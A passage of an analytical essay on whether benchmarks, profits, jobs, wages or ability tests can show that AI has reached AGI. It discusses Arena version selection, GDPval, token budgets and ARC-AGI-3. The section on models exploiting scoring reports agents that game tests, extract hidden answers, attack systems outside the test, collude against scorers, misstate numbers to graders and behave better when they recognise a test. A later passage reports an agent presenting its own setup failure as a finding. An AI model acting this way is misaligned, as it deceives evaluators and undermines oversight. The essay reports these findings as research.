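In practice the effect is smaller, because all ten versions do the same tasks and so their errors are not independent. If those tasks happen to suit this kind of model, all ten score too high, and choosing among them does not increase that error. The developer can only select for luck that differs between versions, such as a lenient grader or an unusually good slide deck.

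If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves to 2.6 points and the best version averages 50.6%, still above the threshold. With a correlation of 0.9, the gain is 1.6 points and the best version averages 49.6%, just below it. GDPval also collects nine comparisons per task for each model, which averages out some of the luck.

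The Arena let developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million Arena comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

How much this raised their scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but describe the result inconsistently. In one place, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of votes against the other model, compared with 64% for a 100-point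 lead.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as inflation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the Arena's side of the dispute, distinguishes between choosing a version that is really better and choosing one that was lucky. It treats the first as part of a benchmark's job, which seems right because customers get the better version too. Choosing a lucky version matters less over time on the Arena because new visitors keep voting on new questions.

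Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. That is true, but a developer allowed to publish either score would still publish 1069. (Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.)

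A fixed test such as GDPval doesn't add new questions, so a lucky score stays too high until somebody repeats the test with new tasks or graders.

### Tools, time and money

Test conditions can also make scores too low. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham suspected that the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents understated what models could do. The index's first tests had a short time limit, and one of its scaffolds steered every model towards the same video generator, Veo 3, so a model could fail a project because Veo garbled the text on screen. In APEX-Agents, models had to manage 79 tools, many of which repackaged ordinary programming tools that the models could probably have used directly. Brand and Burnham expected a simpler coding scaffold to work better, but they didn't test one.

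The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how a model's performance changes with its budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

The effect was much larger when AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

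Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. A test such as Agents' Last Exam, with projects that took experts days or weeks, could therefore badly understate a model's ability if the budget is too small. However, extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a healthcare test. AISI thinks they help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Much paid work doesn't offer such feedback. For example, an agent can't run a marketing plan to see whether it works.

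Generous conditions can also make a score too high. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind AISI's budget findings, let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. Some tests count a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so the model would pass a threshold of 50%. But an employer would receive five pieces of work, on average only one of them good, and somebody would have to find it. Software tests may quickly identify a working program, but checking five legal opinions could take longer than writing one.

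OpenAI used a fairer form of repetition in one GDPval experiment. GPT-5 produced four pieces of work for a task, and a GPT-5 judge chose the best one without access to the expert graders' verdicts. An employer could set up the same process.

### Models that exploit the scoring

AI agents can also inflate their scores without help from developers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

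The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts avoids both problems but removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures reliable and relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are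 improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it checked, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat in some of its hacking tests, although none had been instructed to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the test or probed the scoring software. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

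An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reads transcripts by hand and believes that cheating has not inflated any of its published results. Reading transcripts takes time, but asking the model is a poor substitute. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either.

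Agents can also work together against a test. METR and Redwood Research found this in August when they investigated OpenAI agents that had tried to learn how they were being scored and to trick the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Most of this evidence comes from programming and hacking, where software checks the answers. Agents' Last Exam also uses automatic checks, so it may have similar weaknesses. People grade GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so an agent has less opportunity to tamper with the grading, but it can still mislead the graders. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in tests, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A busy grader could easily miss a mismatch like that in a spreadsheet.

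Newer models may exceed their limits less often. OpenAI designed a test of whether models go beyond what they are allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, attacked something outside its authorised target or otherwise went beyond it 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and a model can exploit weak marking without leaving its authorised target.

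### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because of signs that it is being tested. In one experiment, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

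Anthropic's audits suggest that its models are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings, so the count can include cases where the model didn't mention a test.

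These were audits of behaviour rather than tests of paid work, and the 43% doesn't show whether recognising a test would raise or lower a score. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. A model might take more care when it recognises a test, and so look more reliable than it is at work. It could also do worse on purpose if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions, though neither set of results shows this happening.

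An employer has no reason to tell a model that its work is part of a benchmark, so for the task peralice used, 34% is probably a better estimate than 7% of the rate an employer would get.

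## Does a high score mean that AI can do the job?

A test can mislead even if nobody has gamed it. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of preparing price quotes, reports and slide decks. An employer would learn that it is good at those tasks, but not whether it could replace an account manager, who also has to work out which customers need a quote. This is a question of construct validity, because an economic definition of AGI is about the ability to do work, which can involve more than the tasks tested.

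### What the tests leave out of a job

Brand and Burnham raised this problem in February 2026 in their review of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In all three tests, the AI gets one fixed request, works alone and submits its files once. It can't ask what the client meant or show anyone a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply everything the task needs and nothing else, and none of the three requires the AI to know a company's policies or strategy.

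Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs. They expect that people would delegate more tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking, as many programmers already do.

Their argument is about the tests rather than the models, so the higher scores since then don't refute it. It is weaker for freelance work, though, because freelancers often start from a written brief and know little about the client's business. The charter refers to "work" rather than jobs, which could mean that doing most tasks well is enough, but it also requires "highly autonomous" systems. A system that needs a person to specify every task in full is not very autonomous.

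In an appendix, *GDPval* describes a test of how much the benchmark's detailed requests help. OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI ran this experiment on an earlier version of the tasks, so the win rates are not comparable with the published scores.

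The result supports Brand and Burnham, but the professionals in GDPval knew the full context, and the paper describes no test of professionals who got only the short request. They might have done worse too. In a real office they would probably have asked a colleague for the missing details, which GPT-5 couldn't do.

AA-Briefcase, a newer test, requires the AI to find the context itself. According to Schreiner's *New benchmark reveals top AI models solve only 3%*, it sets projects that would take weeks and scatters the information across emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3% of the tasks. It scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, but the tests also differ in subject and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of scattered information alone. Stronger models have also appeared since.

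### What the graders don't check

A test can also require a realistic piece of work but score only part of it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined three tests of knowledge work and found that all three check less than they require.

Hua and colleagues' clearest example comes from APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering. One task asks the AI to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check, for example, whether the script runs and whether it puts a non-empty file in the right place. None of them compares the uploaded list with the original, so a script that uploads invented users would pass. The researchers wrote three scripts that altered the data, and all three passed the six tests, but one extra check caught them.

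Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them, work with altered data could pass every test. A model could therefore alter data by mistake and still get full marks, and whoever used the list next would have to deal with the error. The finding doesn't show that any model has passed this way.

Hua and colleagues distinguish such gaps from deliberate limits. If a task requires a correct upload, the test should check that the upload is correct. If a GDPval task requires a document about a grant, the test need not cover the later sign-off and filing, as long as nobody cites the score as evidence that AI can manage grants.

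### How much time a perfect score would save

*GDPval* includes a calculation that makes the difference between faster work and automated work more concrete. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, checks the result and does the whole task again by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to check its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the professional would take alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109.

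GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, so M is about 4.5 minutes. With its win rate of 39.0%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so a professional using the model works only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down.

By the same formula, if the win rate reached 100%, the last term would be zero and the task would take 113.5 minutes, almost all of it checking. That speed-up of about 3.6 times would transform many offices, but a person would still spend nearly two hours on every task. To save more time, employers would have to check less, and a test score alone may not give them enough confidence to do that.

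The calculation is probably too pessimistic in some ways. Professionals can correct a poor draft instead of starting again, and they may get quicker at checking. They also have to check their own work, which the formula leaves out.

A win rate doesn't measure how serious a model's mistakes are. In OpenAI's review of GPT-5's losses, experts rated roughly 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. A win rate counts these failures the same as a narrow loss to a better-written report, but one of them could cost an employer more than the model had saved on hundreds of other tasks.

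### The case for testing ability anyway

OpenAI doesn't present GDPval as a test of whole jobs, and the paper lists among its limitations that the tasks are fully specified and done in one pass. OpenAI argues for testing ability because figures on adoption or GDP growth lag behind what a technology can do. Electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. A test can measure a model before any employer has bought it.

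This argument is strong for a government that wants time to prepare. It also fits the charter, whose criterion is whether AI outperforms people, not whether employers have started using it.

But an early warning is useful only if it is usually right. Suppose AI scores very well on tests of paid work and employers still use it for little. Employers may be slow to reorganise, in which case the tests were right and adoption will follow. Or the tests may have left out parts of the job that the AI can't do. Adoption figures could look the same for years in both cases, so researchers need another way to find out whether a high score means that AI can do the job.

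### Do economic tests measure anything different?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether tests of paid work measure anything that ordinary AI tests don't. It uses a public leaderboard's scores from 6 July 2026, which covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each one a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, two tests of conversational agents, and a test of work at a computer's command line. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

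Zhu ran two kinds of test. The first looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. For example, when a class takes exams in physics, chemistry, French and German, pupils who do well in one subject usually do well in the others, which suggests a general ability. If the French and German marks are more closely correlated than general ability would explain, languages form a second "factor".

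The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The first factor explained 79% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks, the equivalent of 9.53 benchmarks. The second explained the equivalent of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to stand out from chance under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so Zhu also repeated the analysis after removing the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. Still, only one factor passed the rule.

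The second test hides the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicts them from the other eleven benchmarks. Predictions from the simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and predictions from three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, both overall and for three of the four economic benchmarks separately.

The three factors improved predictions even though the first test had found only one factor. Zhu attributes this to the first test being stricter. A pattern can be too weak to count as a separate factor and still improve predictions a little.

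The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information was not specifically economic. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate on the economic benchmarks.

A general index therefore provides most of the information needed to tell which of two models ranks higher on tests of paid work. This is a reason to doubt that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability, but they could still measure the right one, because paid work may mostly require general ability.

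Neither of Zhu's tests can show whether a high score means that AI can do the job, because neither used an economic outcome from outside the leaderboard, such as whether clients accepted the work or a company got more done. If every benchmark gives models unusually clear instructions, the scores can agree closely and still all overstate how well models handle unclear ones. Zhu acknowledges that the study does not show whether the scores predict performance on realistic professional work.

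A further problem for a definition of AGI is that correlations describe the order of the models, not how good they are. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread, as this kind of analysis requires. That removes the difference between a test on which the best model gets 74% and one on which it gets 4%. Two tests could rank every model identically even if some models passed a 50% threshold on one test and none did on the other. The leaderboard's version of GDPval couldn't show whether a model had passed such a threshold anyway because, as Brand and Burnham explain, its AI judge compares models only with one another, not with professionals.

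### What happens in real workplaces

Some AI organisations have begun to publish results from their own work. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its researchers use coding agents. These figures are closer to real use than a benchmark, because they cover tasks that researchers actually gave to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished without human help:

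| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both tasks are part of building AI, so a company that automated the first would still need people for the second.

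The rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose agents keep succeeding at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52%. If they learn from experience and make three-quarters of the tasks monitoring, the rate rises to 65.5%, although the agents are no better. If they grow more confident and delegate harder tasks, the rate falls. OpenAI warned that what its researchers delegate may have changed, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

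Agents can be very useful even when they often fail to finish a task alone. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. People who work at an AI company may be unusually keen on AI, and nobody had to give anything up. Still, the answers suggest a large gain in productivity, and giving up staff to keep agents would partly replace people with AI. OpenAI does not claim to have replaced its researchers. Udinmwen (2026) quotes it in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

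Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review, has instead tested models on its own employees' work and held them to the same standard as those employees. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

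By October the models were doing much better. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements across five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. They still call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

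Some of the mistakes were serious. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the conclusion could have published a false result, and would have had to check how the experiment was set up to find the mistake.

An AI that meets 65% of the requirements can still be far from doing the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95%, it meets all ten about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some are harder than others, but the pattern suggests that an employer might see little benefit for years and then quickly become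 able to hand over many tasks.

Three weeks later, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability.

That result is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because Epoch's tasks depend more on judgement and on knowing how Epoch does things. Epoch is one small research organisation, so its results may not apply to an accounting firm or a call centre.

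Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but a test of whether AI can do most of a job would have to keep it and count it as a success.

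## Would profits, jobs or tests of general ability be harder to game?

Benchmarks of paid work only approximate the work itself, so one alternative is to look at market outcomes. If AI can do most valuable work, it should eventually earn money, fill jobs or change wages. Another alternative is to test general ability directly, on the theory that a machine with a person's abilities could learn a person's job. Neither approach relies on a fixed set of office tasks, but both can mislead, and they differ greatly in how long they take to produce an answer.

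### Making money

Profit is harder to fake than a benchmark score because customers spend their own money, but it depends on much more than what an AI can do. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly set a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about that much in 2024, mainly from advertising, and this was not widely seen as evidence of AGI.

Suppose a company's AI can do a job for $5 that people do for $100. If no other company has such an AI, it might charge $90 and make $85 per job, for a profit of $102 billion on 1.2 billion jobs. If a rival launches an equally good AI and competition cuts the price to $6, the same number of jobs yields a profit of $1.2 billion, shared between the two companies, which is almost 99% less even though the AI is no worse. A company with little competition can therefore pass a profit threshold with a weaker AI than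 a company with many rivals.

Profit also depends on accounting methods. Suppose the company has $60 billion left after running costs in a year when it spends $50 billion on training. Its profit that year is $10 billion if it counts the whole training bill at once, but $50 billion if it spreads the bill over five years. The reported threshold was a running total, so the two methods would eventually give the same result, but they could date the arrival of AGI years apart. The company could also reach the total sooner by cutting research, which would probably make its next model worse.

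Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a much smaller test in 2023. An AI would get $100,000 and an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine). It would have to devise a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale (Fortune, 2023). According to Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, he wanted to know whether a machine could have a meaningful impact in the world, not whether it was intelligent. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he repeated the idea in January 2026. By then he had added the word "legally", which rules out the most obvious ways to cheat, and he described a pass as a milestone on the way to AGI.

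This test has no answers to leak, and it produces a result within months. Its main weakness is luck. An AI that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair gamble for $1 million would have a 10% chance of winning. If a developer ran ten copies, each with its own $100,000, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, even though the ten would make no profit on average. Online sales also depend partly on luck, because products can take off or flop for reasons that no seller controls. Testers could deal with this by announcing the number of attempts in advance and adding up the money from all of them.

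Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objects that most people would fail too. Failing doesn't show that an AI falls short of human ability. The result also depends on who else has the same AI. The first seller to use it might make a fortune, but if thousands used it at once, competition would probably erase most of the profit.

### Doing the job

Jobs are closer than profits to what OpenAI's charter describes. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of jobs they could do would measure progress. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, considered this test more demanding than ones that require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house or earn a university degree.

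Nilsson's wording is about what machines can do, not what employers use them for. Counting the jobs that AI has taken can understate what it can do, though the count is tempting because governments already publish employment figures. For example, if the law requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription, doctors will keep that work however good AI becomes.

Workers can also slow automation, because an AI often has to learn a job from the person doing it. That person can withhold context or deal with customers where monitoring software can't record it. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes how Meta installed software on employees' computers in April 2026 to record their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and by June Meta had scaled the programme back. In the paper's economic model,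 AI can eliminate jobs that it never automates and create jobs that pay more than they produce. Job counts could therefore overstate or understate what AI can do.

AI's economic effects may also be too small to notice. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three paths for the economy to 2030. In the modest one, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work but adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. An ordinary recession moves both figures much more.

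Ben Mann's test avoids most of these problems because each trial needs only one employer. According to *Economic Turing Test*, a summary of his proposal, an employer contracts an agent for one or three months and learns only afterwards that it was a machine. The agent would have to deal with vague requests, colleagues and company rules, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out. The employer also has a reason to judge the work carefully because they are paying for it.

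The secrecy makes the test less fair, though. An agent could improve its chances by delaying its replies or inventing excuses to avoid video calls, which wouldn't help an employer. An excellent agent might reveal that it is a machine by finishing a week's work in ten minutes. No machine could pass for a person in a job that requires being physically present, however well it did the work. In a fairer version, employers would know that some of their new hires were machines and would say at the end which ones they would keep.

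Developers could also choose undemanding employers, so someone else would have to assign the agents to employers at random. That would be expensive, because ten trials in each of the 923 occupations on the US government's list would take 9,230 placements. The developer might well have replaced the model before the trials finished.

### Wages as an early sign

*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an October essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, defines thresholds for AI by how it transforms the economy. Summarising the work, Imas predicted that wages would probably change before employment and the structure of markets.

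The paper behind the essay, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), gives the reasoning in a model economy of 14 people. Six are coders, with a score of 9 for coding and 1 for writing. Six are writers, with the opposite scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 for both but help everyone else work together. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

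Competence is low if either skill is low. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 when working alone. A coder and a writer together average 5 for each skill, so their competence is 5. A test of individuals would not measure this gain, and it would rank the coordinators last even though firms pay them well.

Imas and colleagues then add "minimal AGI" to the model, meaning an AI that matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. Firms can run as many copies as they like for the cost of the computing, which drives down the price of what people produce. Specialists' pay falls by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' pay falls by 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI. But all 14 people keep their jobs, because teams with complementary skills can still compete. The AI's effect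 would therefore show up in a measure of wages but not in a count of lost jobs.

The count of jobs lost could stay at zero until very late. In a variant where people have better alternatives to this work, Imas and colleagues gradually improve the AI's coordination. All 12 specialists remain employed until its coordination score reaches about 0.85, and then they all lose their jobs at once.

Wages would be hard to game directly, because no developer can fake a country's payroll, but they are also hard to interpret. Pay in an occupation can fall because of a recession or foreign competition, so someone has to estimate what it would have been without AI. Two companies with opposite interests would probably favour different estimates. Even the direction of AI's effect on wages is uncertain. Firms change their size and mix of workers as AI improves, and in the model this can reverse AI's direct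 effect on wages. In another variant of the model, pay is already at the lowest level people will accept, so it stays flat while specialists' jobs disappear.

The economic signs of AGI should be clearer in the long run, but by then nobody would need a test. Restrepo (2025) argues that with AGI, wages would approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP would approach zero.

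The model also shows a problem with profit thresholds. Its firms only break even, because competitors can enter the market and copy the AI, so no AI would make $100 billion in profit, however capable it became.

Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and describe the results as scenarios rather than forecasts. Their thresholds are levels of ability, which wages reflect only indirectly, so somebody would still have to measure a real AI's competence and coordination to find out whether it had reached minimal AGI. Imas says most benchmarks don't yet track coordination.

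### Testing the abilities that people have

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI without any economic measures. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, following a theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. It covers ten abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, working memory, and processing images and sound. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a system needs 100% to qualify as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those results are from 2025, so today's models would probably do better.

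The 100% threshold makes one kind of gaming much harder. A company can reach "most" work by concentrating on the work that is easiest to automate, but it can't make up for a missing ability in this battery by improving the others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Even with full marks for everything else, it would have scored only 90%.

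The requirement may be too strict. Sound accounts for 10% of the score, so a deaf professor would fail, as would an AI that could run a law firm but couldn't follow the rhythm of a song.

The battery also has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities, give examples, and let testers add the best tests available at the time. This stops developers from memorising the answers, but two testers can choose different questions and reach different scores, and a tester could pick questions to get a particular result. Developers can also train for each ability on the list. For memory, they could add software that saves notes and looks them up later. A psychologist would care whether this is memory or a substitute for it, but an employer who only needs the AI to remember last week's instructions probably wouldn't.

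Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, warns that human tests can mislead when given to AI, because they were designed to tell people apart. Sühr and colleagues raised the same problem with exams and personality tests. The battery reduces it by testing many narrow abilities separately, so researchers don't have to infer a good memory from a good vocabulary. But each test may still work differently for a machine.

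Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't measure economically valuable know-how or directly predict automation. A perfect score wouldn't show that an AI could perform surgery, and an AI that scored 60% might already be able to do a lot of paid work.

### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because a system can acquire almost any skill with enough practice. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

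Its ARC-AGI benchmarks test learning with unfamiliar puzzles. In a 2025 competition on the second version, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The test also counts the player's actions. For comparison, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median count among those who completed each level.

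When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

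With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. The results also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
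| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At high effort in both cases, the gap is 45 points rather than 37.

The 99.9% score isn't obviously inflated. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter manages the model's memory and contains no advice about the games. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a business that bought Astra would want the memory features on. ARC Prize also has good reasons to keep the standard scaffold, which allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that scaffold. But whether Astra passed an 80% threshold would depend on which scaffold was used.

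OpenAI used the higher figure when it launched the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on that figure. That seems too strong, since Brockman tied the new era to computer use.

Astra played impressively by either standard. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. ARC Prize also found in Astra's notes that the model had invented a compact shorthand for each game's rules and its own plans, which is better evidence of learning than a score alone.

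But the count of actions leaves out any practice before the game starts. A teenager who has played hundreds of video games will learn a new one quickly, and a model could have practised on many thousands of similar games during training. ARC Prize's results can't show how much of Astra's advantage came from such practice. To measure Chollet's kind of efficiency properly, testers would need to know what was in the training data, which companies rarely disclose.

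ARC Prize had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

### When ability and the market disagree

Ability tests can produce results before a model is on sale, and those results don't depend on licensing laws, prices or resentful employees. Zhu's study suggests they may also predict fairly well which models will rank higher on tests of paid work, but not what score on a general test would correspond to half of the economy's work.

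Developers can train for ability tests too, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from near zero to saturation within months. Training for an economic measure is at least more likely to produce something useful. If a developer trains an agent until employers want to keep it after three months, those employers have gained a good worker. Training a model to master puzzle games may help nobody if the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. Economic measures also address whether a machine will be able to do people's jobs, which is what many people want to know when they ask about AGI.

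Blind hiring seems the best of the market measures. It could give a result within months, while wages and profits might take years, and researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else. It could also help them distinguish slow adoption from flaws in the tests. If employers in random trials wanted to keep an AI that few companies were using, slow adoption would be a likelier explanation than flawed tests.

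## How can a threshold keep the same meaning over the years?

Hiring trials, profit targets and benchmarks might all have to run for years to detect when AI crosses a threshold. A test can get easier or harder in that time even if nobody edits it, so a score of 50% in 2028 may not reflect the same ability as 50% in 2025.

### How a test changes with age

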